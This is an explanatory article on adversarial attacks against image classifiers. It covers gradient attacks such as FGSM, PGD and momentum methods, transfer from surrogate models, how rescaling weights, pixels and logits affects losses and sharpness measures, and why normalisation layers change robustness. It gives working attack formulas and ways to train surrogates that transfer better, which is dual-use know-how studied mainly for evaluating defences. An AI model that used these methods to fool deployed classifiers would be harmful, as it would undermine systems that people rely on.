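# Scale-invariant adversarial attacks: how rescaling weights, pixels and logits affects transfer between models and tests of defences

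## Adversarial attacks and the quantities that can be rescaled

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The altered picture usually looks unchanged to a person. Researchers compute adversarial examples, using procedures called attacks, to study how networks fail and to test defences. Scale-invariant attacks are a loose group that rely on the observation that multiplying some quantity by a constant changes a classifier's answer little or not at all. The quantity differs between papers and may be the pixel values or the scores that the network produces. Similarly, the weights of many modern networks can grow or shrink without changing the output.

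### Adversarial examples and the budget

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples for a classifier that produces one score for each of K classes and predicts the class with the highest score. If the classifier correctly assigns an image x to class y, then another image x′ is an adversarial example for x when the classifier assigns it to a class other than y, it is a valid image (every pixel value is between 0 and 1), and it lies within a distance ε of x, called the budget.

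The usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value in the image. Work on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, often uses the limit ε = 16/255, which means that no red, green or blue value may change by more than 16 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes, Croce and Hein use ε = 0.031 in one experiment, about 8/255.

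*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early account of why such small changes matter, starting from a linear model whose score is the dot product of a weight vector w and the input x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the largest increase comes from η = ε·sign(w) and equals εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average magnitude of a weight. The effect therefore grows with n even when ε stays the same, and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them. Part of their evidence was an attack built on this assumption, which at ε = 0.25 produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple classifier of handwritten digits and 89.4% in a deeper network. That is a large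 budget, although the digits are nearly black and white and people can still read them.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The scores z₁, …, z_K that a classifier gives the classes are its logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Training and attacks both need a single number for how wrong the classifier is on an image with true class y. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class:

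$$J(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it.

Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the prediction nor the loss. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant doesn't change the prediction either, but it does change the loss. Suppose the logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Its probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If all the logits are multiplied by ten, the probability rises above 0.9999 and the loss falls to about 0.00005. This rescaling can shrink the gradient until the computer rounds it to zero. An attack that follows the gradient then stalls even though adversarial examples exist, which is called gradient masking.

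### Four gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

One step is cheap, but it treats the loss as linear across the whole budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced it with many small steps of size α. Their method, now generally known as I-FGSM, starts at the clean image and repeats

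$$x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)\big)\big\}$$

where the clipping function moves any value that has strayed outside x ± ε, or outside the valid pixel range, back to the nearest allowed value. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one 8-bit step at a time, for 20 iterations at a budget of 16. They compared the two methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet with a network called Inception v3. The one-step attack halved accuracy even at a budget of 2, then gained almost nothing as the budget grew to 32. I-FGSM caused more errors at every budget below 48, with finer changes to the picture.

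Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, uses the same update but begins at a random point inside the budget:

$$x_0 = x + u,\quad u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big)$$

Here Π_ε projects back into the allowed set, which for the ℓ∞ norm is the clipping above. The random start lets an attacker run PGD several times on one image and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Croce and Hein later traced overestimates of robustness to PGD's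 fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, so the conjecture needs qualifying.

Momentum I-FGSM, or MI-FGSM, comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It keeps a running sum g of past gradients, with a decay factor μ, and steps along the sign of that sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t,y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t,y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

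With step size α = ε/T over T iterations, the total movement cannot exceed the budget ε. Setting μ = 0 gives I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by its ℓ₁ norm (the sum of its absolute values) because they noticed that gradients vary in size between iterations, and without the division a few large ones would dominate the accumulated gradient.

All four attacks therefore discard the length of the gradient. Multiplying the whole gradient by a positive constant does not change their steps, as long as its entries do not round to zero.

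### White-box and transfer attacks

Each of these formulas uses the gradient of the model under attack, and computing that gradient requires the model's weights. A white-box attack uses the target's own weights and gradients. A transfer attack does not need them. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a surrogate model whose weights are available, then tries them on the target. This can work because networks trained on similar data often make the same mistakes.

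How often adversarial examples transfer depends heavily on the attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. It tested the basic attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a budget of 16/255, using the convolutional network ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The iterative ones took ten steps. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that each of three networks misclassified. VGG-16 is also a convolutional network, while ViT is a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture.

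| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate itself) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |

I-FGSM almost always succeeds against the surrogate but does worse than the one-step method against both other networks. Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which an iterative attack reaches a local maximum of the loss that is specific to the surrogate. Momentum steadies the direction of the steps and restores some transfer without weakening the white-box attack, but it does not restore much across architectures, and even less against defended models. In their experiments, momentum examples computed on Inception v3 succeeded 48.8% of the time against Inception v4 but 15.1% of the time against an Inception v3 that had undergone adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data.

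A model can look much safer under transfer attacks than under white-box attacks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 46% accurate against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% accurate against transfer attacks.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Papers on transfer usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the target misclassifies. Papers on defences usually report robust accuracy, the share that the model still classifies correctly under attack. On the same model, a stronger attack has a higher success rate and leaves a lower robust accuracy. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) is an exception because it studies transfer but reports the target's accuracy, so its lowest figures mark the strongest attacks.

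The denominators differ as well. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts the success rate only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Under that definition, *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) relates the two measures by

$$\text{success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

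where clean accuracy is accuracy without any attack. Wang and colleagues instead count every adversarial example that the target gets wrong, whether or not the target had the clean image right. This probably explains an oddity in their results. Against one adversarially trained model, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM all score between 39.7% and 40.6%, although they differ widely elsewhere. Most of that 40% is likely to be images that the model misclassifies with no attack at all.

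The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose one model has 60% clean and 45% robust accuracy, and another has 90% clean and 50% robust accuracy. The second has higher robust accuracy, but by the formula above the attack succeeds against it 44% of the time, compared with 25% for the first. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) raises the same problem with curves that plot robust accuracy against the budget. These curves depend on the model's clean accuracy, so they do not fairly compare models whose clean accuracies differ.

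### Normalisation layers

Between the input and the logits, most image classifiers contain normalisation layers. Such a layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced (its activations), subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, write the four common types as one formula. For an activation a_i,

$$\hat{a}_i = \frac{a_i - m_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{k \in S_i} a_k, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{k \in S_i}(a_k - m_i)^2 + \delta}$$

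The small constant δ prevents division by zero. The layer then outputs γâ_i + β, where it learns the scale γ and shift β for each channel (the map of responses from one filter). The types of normalization differ only in S_i, the set of activations that share a mean and a standard deviation.

| Layer | Activations in the set S_i |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | same channel, over all images in the batch and all positions |
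| Layer normalisation | same image, over all channels and positions |
| Instance normalisation | same image and same channel, over all positions |
| Group normalisation | same image and same group of channels, over all positions |

Group normalisation divides the C channels into G groups, 32 by default. With G = 1 it becomes layer normalisation, and with G = C it becomes instance normalisation.

Batch normalisation has a peculiarity that the others lack. During training it computes its statistics from the current batch of images, but Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), who introduced it in *Batch Normalization*, wanted a trained network's output to depend on the input alone. At test time the layer therefore uses a stored mean E[a] and variance Var[a], estimated from the training data; in practice, as Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *Spooky Action at a Distance*, these are moving averages.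 The layer becomes a fixed linear function:

$$y = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[a]+\delta}}\, a + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\, \mathrm{E}[a]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[a]+\delta}}\right)$$

Wu and He even say that batch normalisation performs no normalisation at test time. If all the activations entering a layer-normalisation layer double, their mean and standard deviation double too, and the output stays the same apart from the effect of δ. In a trained batch-normalisation layer, the same doubling changes the output because the stored statistics stay fixed.

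### Four kinds of scale

Two attacks have "scale-invariant" in their names. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Scale-Invariant Method (SIM), a transfer attack that averages gradients over copies of the image with darker pixel values. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces SI-PGD, a white-box attack that replaces the logits in the loss with angles between the network's last features and its final weights. Neither attack resizes the image, whereas the Diverse Input Method randomly resizes and pads it at each iteration.

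| Quantity | What is multiplied | What stays the same | Attacks that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | the weights of a layer, by a positive constant | the output of a normalisation layer placed directly after it, if that layer computes its statistics afresh | none of the attacks above, which change only the image |
| Pixel values | every pixel value, for example by 1/2 or 1/4 | height and width; the loss, approximately | SIM |
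| Image size | height and width in pixels | the scene in the picture; the prediction, often | Diverse Input Method |
| Logits | every logit, by a positive constant | the predicted class, exactly | SI-PGD; the logit-ratio loss in AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks |

The entries for weights and logits follow from algebra, up to the small constant δ in the normalisation formula. Those for pixel values and image size are regularities measured in trained networks, which the architecture does not guarantee and which hold only over some range of scaling factors. If a classifier tolerates darker pixels, an attacker can obtain extra versions of the surrogate without further training, and SIM uses these to improve transfer. Logit rescaling can hinder an attack because it distorts the loss while preserving the decision, and SI-PGD is meant to avoid this problem.

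The abbreviations SI-PGD and SIM can cause confusion about what is rescaled. Lin and colleagues add the prefix "SI" to the names of other attacks to mark the use of pixel-scaled copies, as in SI-NI-FGSM. Despite its name, SI-PGD makes no scaled copies of the image, and SIM computes its loss from ordinary logits. Lin and colleagues also call the pixel multiplier the "scale size", although the image keeps its height and width.

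## What normalisation layers do to the loss when weights are rescaled

Rescaling the weights of a normalised network can leave its output unchanged while changing the gradient and curvature of its loss by amounts that follow from simple algebra. This makes it hard to compare how flat the loss is around two different networks. The comparison matters for attacks because some researchers train surrogates to sit in flat parts of the loss, hoping for better transfer.

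### The invariance and its derivatives

Take one neuron with weight vector w, placed directly before a batch-normalisation layer during training. For the inputs x₁, …, x_B of a batch it computes z_b = w·x_b, and these values have mean m and standard deviation σ. If w becomes cw for some c > 0, every z_b becomes cz_b, the mean becomes cm and the standard deviation becomes cσ. Leaving out the small constant δ, c cancels:

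$$\mathrm{BN}(cz_b) = \gamma\,\frac{cz_b - cm}{c\sigma} + \beta = \gamma\,\frac{z_b - m}{\sigma} + \beta = \mathrm{BN}(z_b)$$

All later layers receive the same numbers as before, so L(cw) = L(w), where L is the loss as a function of the weights for a fixed batch of images. The factor c must be positive, because the standard deviation stays positive and a negative c would flip the sign of the normalised value.

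In a convolutional layer with batch or instance normalisation, multiplying each filter by its own positive constant leaves the loss unchanged. Layer and group normalisation compute one mean and one standard deviation over several channels, so the filters that share them must all be multiplied by the same constant.

Differentiating both sides of L(cw) = L(w) with respect to w gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w). Differentiating again brings out a second factor of c. Hence

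$$\nabla L(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(w), \qquad \nabla^2 L(cw) = \frac{1}{c^2}\,\nabla^2 L(w)$$

Differentiating with respect to c instead, and then setting c = 1, gives ∇L(w)·w = 0. The gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector because moving along w never changes the loss. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, based their account of training with batch normalisation on the two facts about the gradient.

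As an example, let the batch be the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), let γ = 1 and β = 0, and let the loss be 2 minus the normalised output for the first input.

| Quantity | w = (3, 4) | w = (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| z for the four inputs | 7, −1, 1, −7 | 14, −2, 2, −14 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 10 |
| Normalised outputs | 1.4, −0.2, 0.2, −1.4 | 1.4, −0.2, 0.2, −1.4 |
| Loss | 0.6 | 0.6 |
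| Gradient with respect to w | (−0.032, 0.024) | (−0.016, 0.012) |
| Second derivative at right angles to w | 0.056 | 0.014 |

Doubling the weights halves the gradient and quarters the curvature. The dot product of gradient and weights is −0.096 + 0.096 = 0 in the first column.

The constant δ makes the cancellation slightly inexact because it doesn't scale with the weights. With δ = 0.00001 and a variance of 25, the effect is negligible. But if the weights shrink by a factor of 1,000, the variance falls to 0.000025 and the first output drops from 1.4 to about 1.18. Arora and colleagues suggest scaling δ with the weights, which restores exact invariance, though they note that the ordinary constant matters only in extreme cases.

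### Weight size still matters during training

When the loss doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, its gradient is at right angles to them, so each gradient step lengthens them. With a learning rate of 1, one step takes (3, 4) to (3.032, 3.976), which raises the squared length from 25 to 25.0016. Longer weights have smaller gradients, and a step of a given size turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. The learning rate η therefore acts roughly like η/‖w‖². Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, works against the growth.

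Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, proved that for a loss that doesn't change when the weights are rescaled, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay produces the same sequence of functions as training without weight decay and with an exponentially growing learning rate. For the first phase of training a 32-layer residual network, the equivalent schedule multiplied the learning rate by 1.481 every epoch. The weights grew exponentially, but the network still trained normally.

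Two networks that compute the same function can therefore start to compute different functions as soon as training continues. Yi (2021), in *Accelerating Training of Batch Normalization*, initialised a small network for handwritten digits with very unequal weight sizes, and ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did very poorly. Multiplying each weight vector's gradient by the vector's squared length solved the problem, since the updates then scale with the weights. The size of the initial weights can thus influence which surrogate an attacker gets from training. This effect arises during training, so it does not apply to rescaling a finished surrogate.

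### Parameters that escape the invariance

The main exception is the final classification layer, which turns features into logits. Usually no normalisation follows it, so multiplying its weights (and its biases, if it has any) by c multiplies the logits by c. Li and Arora avoid this by leaving the last layer at its random initial values, which earlier work had found did not hurt accuracy.

Arora and colleagues class the scale γ and shift β as scale-dependent in general, but in the many networks that use the ReLU activation, most of them can be rescaled without changing the loss. ReLU passes positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for c > 0. If one layer's γ and β are both multiplied by c, the factor passes through the ReLU and the next set of weights, and the next batch normalisation removes it. Rescaling the last normalisation layer's γ and β can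 still change the loss, because no later layer cancels the factor.

Residual networks need more care because they add the outputs of different branches. If only one of two outputs is scaled by c, their sum has no common factor to cancel. Li and Arora check for this by tracking the power of c through each module of the network, and they insert an extra normalisation layer in the shortcuts that reduce image size. They also find that a bias added just before batch or instance normalisation has no effect, because the layer subtracts the mean of each channel. With layer or group normalisation the bias does have an effect, and if all the network's parameters are multiplied by c, the weighted sum can be scaled by c² while the bias is scaled only by c.

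### Stored statistics at test time

The cancellation fails for batch normalisation at test time, when the layer uses stored statistics. In the example, the stored mean and variance might be 0 and 25. If the weights double and these values don't change, the first output becomes 14/5 = 2.8 instead of 1.4.

Restoring the old function requires multiplying the stored mean by c and the stored variance by c², or estimating both again from data. The stored statistics also need correcting whenever someone edits weights after training. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) built one of their surrogates by averaging the weights from the last quarter of training. They then updated its batch-normalisation statistics with one pass over the CIFAR-10 training data, or over 10% of the data for ImageNet. The other types of normalisation don't need this correction.

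### Why raw sharpness is ambiguous

A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Many researchers believe that flat minima generalise better to new data, although Gubri and colleagues note that the point is in dispute. One common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature in the steepest direction. The other is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance ρ of the weights:

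$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert_2 \le \rho} L(w+v) - L(w)$$

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the highest loss within a fixed distance of the weights are both measures of sharpness that depend on the size of the weights. Multiplying all the scale-invariant weights of a network by 10 divides their Hessian by 100 without changing any prediction. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, point out that the largest eigenvalue can therefore be made as small as one likes. Shrinking the weights raises the fixed-distance measure. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BN-invariant Sharpness Regularizes the Training Model to Better Generalization*, prove this by shrinking a normalised layer until the point with all its weights at zero lies within the fixed distance. The search region then contains a network with a dead layer, which can do no better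 than a constant guess, so the measured sharpness is high however good the original network was.

The problem also arises without normalisation. In a plain ReLU network, one can multiply a layer by 3 and the next layer's weights by 1/3 without changing the function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) shows more generally that every minimum has an equivalent that is infinitely flat and another that is infinitely sharp. *Position* (2025), a critique of measures meant to predict generalisation, turns the equivalence of Li and Arora into a test. It inflates the weights throughout training while keeping the function at each step the same. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights then grows enormously, while the test error stays the same.

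### Sharpness measures that do not depend on weight scale

The simplest repair is to rescale the weights to unit length before measuring sharpness. Lyu and colleagues define spherical sharpness as the largest Hessian eigenvalue at w/‖w‖. Both columns of the example above reduce to w = (0.6, 0.8), where the curvature at right angles to w is 1.4. They trained a fully scale-invariant VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 using full-batch gradient descent with weight decay. It fitted the training data perfectly after about 680 steps, with 69.1% test accuracy. Over roughly 47,000 further steps, spherical sharpness kept falling and accuracy rose to 72.0%, then reached 84.3% after a period of instability. Removing either batch normalisation or weight decay eliminated the effect. The largest eigenvalue at the original weights would have been a poor guide to this improvement, because in full-batch training it tends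 to rise to about 2 divided by the learning rate and stay there.

A second approach lets the search region grow with the weights. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness as

$$\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}v\rVert_p \le \rho} L(w+v) - L(w)$$

Here T_w is a diagonal matrix that holds the size of each weight or, for convolutions, the length of the filter to which the weight belongs. Multiplying w by c also multiplies T_w and every allowed change v by c. Since L(cw + cv) = L(w + v), the maximum is the same. The proof also covers scaling different parts of the network by different constants, as long as the loss stays the same.

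Kwon and colleagues then varied batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout, and ranked the resulting networks by sharpness and by the gap between training and test loss. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness, with p = 2. For dropout alone, however, the correlation was lower for adaptive sharpness (−0.092) than for ordinary sharpness (0.102).

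Yi and colleagues' BN-sharpness needs less computation. It follows the loss along a single line, in the direction in which the loss changes most, with each part of that direction scaled to the length of the corresponding normalised weight vector. Multiplying the whole Hessian by the squared length of all the weights cancels a rescaling constant shared by the entire network, but not constants that differ between layers. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) warns that the result is therefore not invariant.

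### Why an attacker gains nothing from rescaling

The gradients so far were with respect to the weights, but an attack on images uses the gradient with respect to the input. If f(x; cw) = f(x; w) for every input x, then differentiating both sides with respect to x shows that the input gradient, unlike the weight gradient, is the same at cw as at w.

In the example at test time, with a stored mean of 0 and standard deviation of 5, the output for an input (x₁, x₂) is (3x₁ + 4x₂)/5, and its gradient with respect to the input is (0.6, 0.8). After doubling the weights and the stored standard deviation, the output is (6x₁ + 8x₂)/10 and the gradient is still (0.6, 0.8). So FGSM, PGD and momentum attacks take the same steps on both versions, apart from the effects of δ and rounding. Rescaling the weights and stored standard deviation together therefore cannot improve transfer from a surrogate or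 hide a defended model's gradients.

Scale invariance also limits what raw sharpness can explain about transfer. Multiplying a surrogate's normalised weights by 100 shrinks the Hessian of the loss with respect to those weights by a factor of 10,000, but the surrogate still produces the same adversarial examples. If flatness does help transfer, the relevant measure of flatness must be one that rescaling the weights doesn't change.

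The final layer is again the exception. When its scale grows by c, the logits become cz_i and the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x J = c \sum_{i=1}^{K} (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where y_i is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, and the probabilities p_i come from the rescaled logits. Sign-based attacks ignore the factor c in front, but the change in the probabilities does affect them. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class correct, the second class supplies about 73% of the total weight on the wrong classes and the third about 27%. Once all three logits are ten times larger, the second class supplies more than 99.99%. The gradient may then point in another direction, besides shrinking towards zero.

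### Surrogates trained to flat minima

Gubri and colleagues ran the most detailed test of flat-minimum surrogates. It was already known that, surprisingly, a surrogate often transfers best if its training stops early. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 50 and 100. Transfer to each of ten target networks peaked between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first cut. The sharpness of the loss dropped abruptly at the same time, then slowly rose as transfer declined.

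That timing suggested training for flatness directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this by taking a step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computing the gradient there, and applying that gradient to the original weights. This doubles the computation needed for training. With the usual ρ = 0.05, SAM raised the average success rate over ten CIFAR-10 targets from 56.6% for a fully trained SGD surrogate to 77.3%, compared with 67.7% for the best early-stopped surrogate. On ImageNet, with a smaller ResNet-18 as surrogate, the rate rose from 13.3% to 18.7%.

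A much larger radius worked even better. The paper gives it as 0.3 in the main text but 0.4 in its list of settings. The table shows success rates for ResNet-50 surrogates, averaged over ten targets, with a budget of 4/255 and 50 steps of I-FGSM. "Cost" is the number of passes through the network relative to ordinary SGD.

| Training of the surrogate | ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Cost (ImageNet / CIFAR-10) |
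|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, full training | 17.81 | 56.06 | 1 / 1 |
| SGD, stopped early | 19.97 | 70.16 | 0.77 / 0.36 |
| Weight averaging | 20.83 | 60.26 | 1 / 1 |
| Adversarial training with tiny perturbations | 49.74 | 62.45 | 4 / 8 |
| SAM, large radius | 48.75 | 85.50 | 2 / 2 |
| AGSAM, large radius | 53.14 | 85.72 | 2 / 2 |

AGSAM combines the adaptive search region of Kwon and colleagues with another modification of SAM. The researchers attacked only images that every target classified correctly, so the targets' ordinary mistakes do not inflate these figures. On CIFAR-10 they also repeated everything with three independently trained surrogates.

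Better ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the gain in transfer. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet using SAM with the large radius was 67.89% accurate, below both SGD (69.84%) and SAM with the usual radius (70.29%). Strong regularisation doesn't always improve transfer either, since raising the weight decay of an SGD surrogate made it worse.

A flat convolutional surrogate mostly helps against other convolutional networks. In the first version of their paper, Gubri and colleagues list results for each ImageNet target separately. With SAM at ρ = 0.4, success rose from 44.5% to 85.7% against an independently trained ResNet-50 and from 16.2% to 58.2% against VGG-19, which is also convolutional. Against the vision transformers ViT-B and Swin-S, it rose from 1.8% to 4.0% and from 3.3% to 8.2%. The surrogate with slight adversarial training reached 17.4% against ViT-B and 16.8% against Swin-S.

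Gubri and colleagues measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue and the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of the raw Hessian, computed on 1,000 training images. Neither measure is scale-invariant. Because ResNet-50 contains batch normalisation throughout, some of the slow rise in sharpness late in training could come from weight decay shrinking the weights. Weight decay is a less likely explanation for the sudden drop, because it changes the length of the weights only gradually. The success rates do not depend on any sharpness measure, so the finding that SAM makes better surrogates is better supported than the explanation that flatness is the reason.

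Plain SAM has the same dependence on scale, because a perturbation of fixed size ρ is larger relative to small weights than to large ones. The best ρ for one network may therefore not suit another. AGSAM corrects for this, and it outperformed SAM by about 4 points on ImageNet but barely at all on CIFAR-10. AGSAM also includes the second modification, so these results don't isolate the benefit of scale invariance.

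Other work on transfer points the same way. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) compared several ways of training surrogates. Apart from methods that directly regularise the input gradient or train on adversarial examples, SAM produced networks whose input gradients agreed best with those of other models. Combining SAM with input regularisation generally gave the best transfer on both of its datasets. *LGV* (2022) continues training an ordinary surrogate at a high constant learning rate and collects the weights along the way. It proposes that flatness in weight space produces adversarial examples in flatter regions of the attack loss, so they still work when the surrogate and target differ.

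An attack can also seek flatness in input space, around the adversarial example. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) does this across several surrogates at once. Rescaling normalised weights doesn't change the function, so it doesn't change this kind of flatness, although it does change raw sharpness in weight space. Gubri and colleagues tested whether combining flatness in weight space and input space improves transfer further, using RAP, an attack that looks for flat regions in input space. Against the ImageNet targets at 4/255, RAP raised the success rate of the SGD surrogate from 17.8% to 26.2%, and that of the large-radius SAM surrogate from 48.8% to 56.2%.

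## How the choice of normalisation layer affects vulnerability and transfer

Rescaling the weights of a trained network leaves its adversarial examples unchanged. Adding or removing normalisation layers before training has a much larger effect, because the two versions learn different functions. In the experiments below, the normalised version is usually more accurate on clean images but easier to fool with a white-box attack, and it tends to be a worse surrogate for transfer attacks.

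### Batch normalisation under white-box attack

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained the same architectures with and without batch normalisation and attacked them using 20 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10 the attack budget was 0.03 in normalised pixel units, about 2/255 on the usual scale. For an eight-layer VGG network, batch normalisation raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% but cut accuracy under attack from 52.9% to 35.7%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy under attack fell from 27.1% to 10%. The standard errors are 1 point or less.

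In one set of experiments, the deepest VGG network that could be trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation had 13 layers. Adding batch normalisation to it lowered accuracy under attack by about 12 percentage points. The same experiments included a wide residual network trained with Fixup, an initialisation scheme that lets such networks train with little or no normalisation. The Fixup version, which still contained one batch-normalisation layer, had 20.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 14.9% for the ordinary version.

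Among pre-trained ImageNet VGG models from a public library, those with batch normalisation had 8.5 to 11 points lower top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the five highest scores) under PGD than those without it, at each of four depths. The pattern did not hold for random noise, where batch normalisation improved the accuracy of VGG-16 and VGG-19.

Galloway and colleagues also tested whether weight decay could close the gap. They trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels and attacked them at ε = 0.1. Without weight decay, accuracy under attack was 53.2% for the plain network and 8.6% for the batch-normalised one. Weight decay raised these figures to 87.9% and 66.2%, which still left a gap of more than 20 points.

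### Other normalisation layers and non-robust features

*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) extended the comparison to the other normalisation layers. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, with the change to the image limited to a Euclidean (ℓ₂) length of at most 0.25.

| Normalisation | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
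|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 / 34.0 | 92.2 / 29.2 | 71.6 / 28.0 |
| Batch | 93.7 / 28.6 | 95.6 / 9.2 | 76.5 / 19.5 |
| Layer | 92.5 / 28.9 | 90.4 / 7.2 | 71.1 / 17.4 |
| Instance | 90.7 / 13.4 | 93.4 / 10.8 | 68.0 / 13.7 |
| Group | 92.8 / 26.7 | 92.6 / 6.4 | 74.7 / 20.3 |

The unnormalised network was the most robust in all seven combinations of network and dataset that Benz and colleagues tried, though their paper gives no error bars. A trade-off with clean accuracy doesn't explain this, because the layer-normalised ResNet-50 is slightly less accurate than the unnormalised one on clean ImageNet images and still loses more than 10 points under attack.

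Benz and colleagues propose, as an explanation, that normalisation makes networks rely more on non-robust features, a term from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). A feature is any function that turns an image into a number, and it is useful if that number correlates with the label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation remains under the worst allowed perturbation, and non-robust if a small perturbation can remove that correlation.

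To measure this separately from accuracy, they compared the input gradient at an image with the gradient after adding a little random noise ν:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_x J(x,y)\cdot \nabla_x J(x+\nu,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x,y)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_x J(x+\nu,y)\rVert}\right]$$

A value near 1 means that the gradient hardly turns, so the loss is close to linear around the image. All four types of normalisation lowered this value in standard training. The measure captures only local linearity, and its link to non-robust features is an assumption. The lower linearity does help to explain a reversal in the results, because FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear. Against FGSM at 4/255, the batch-normalised VGG-16 was 51.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 23.3% for the plain one. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have made batch normalisation appear to improve robustness.

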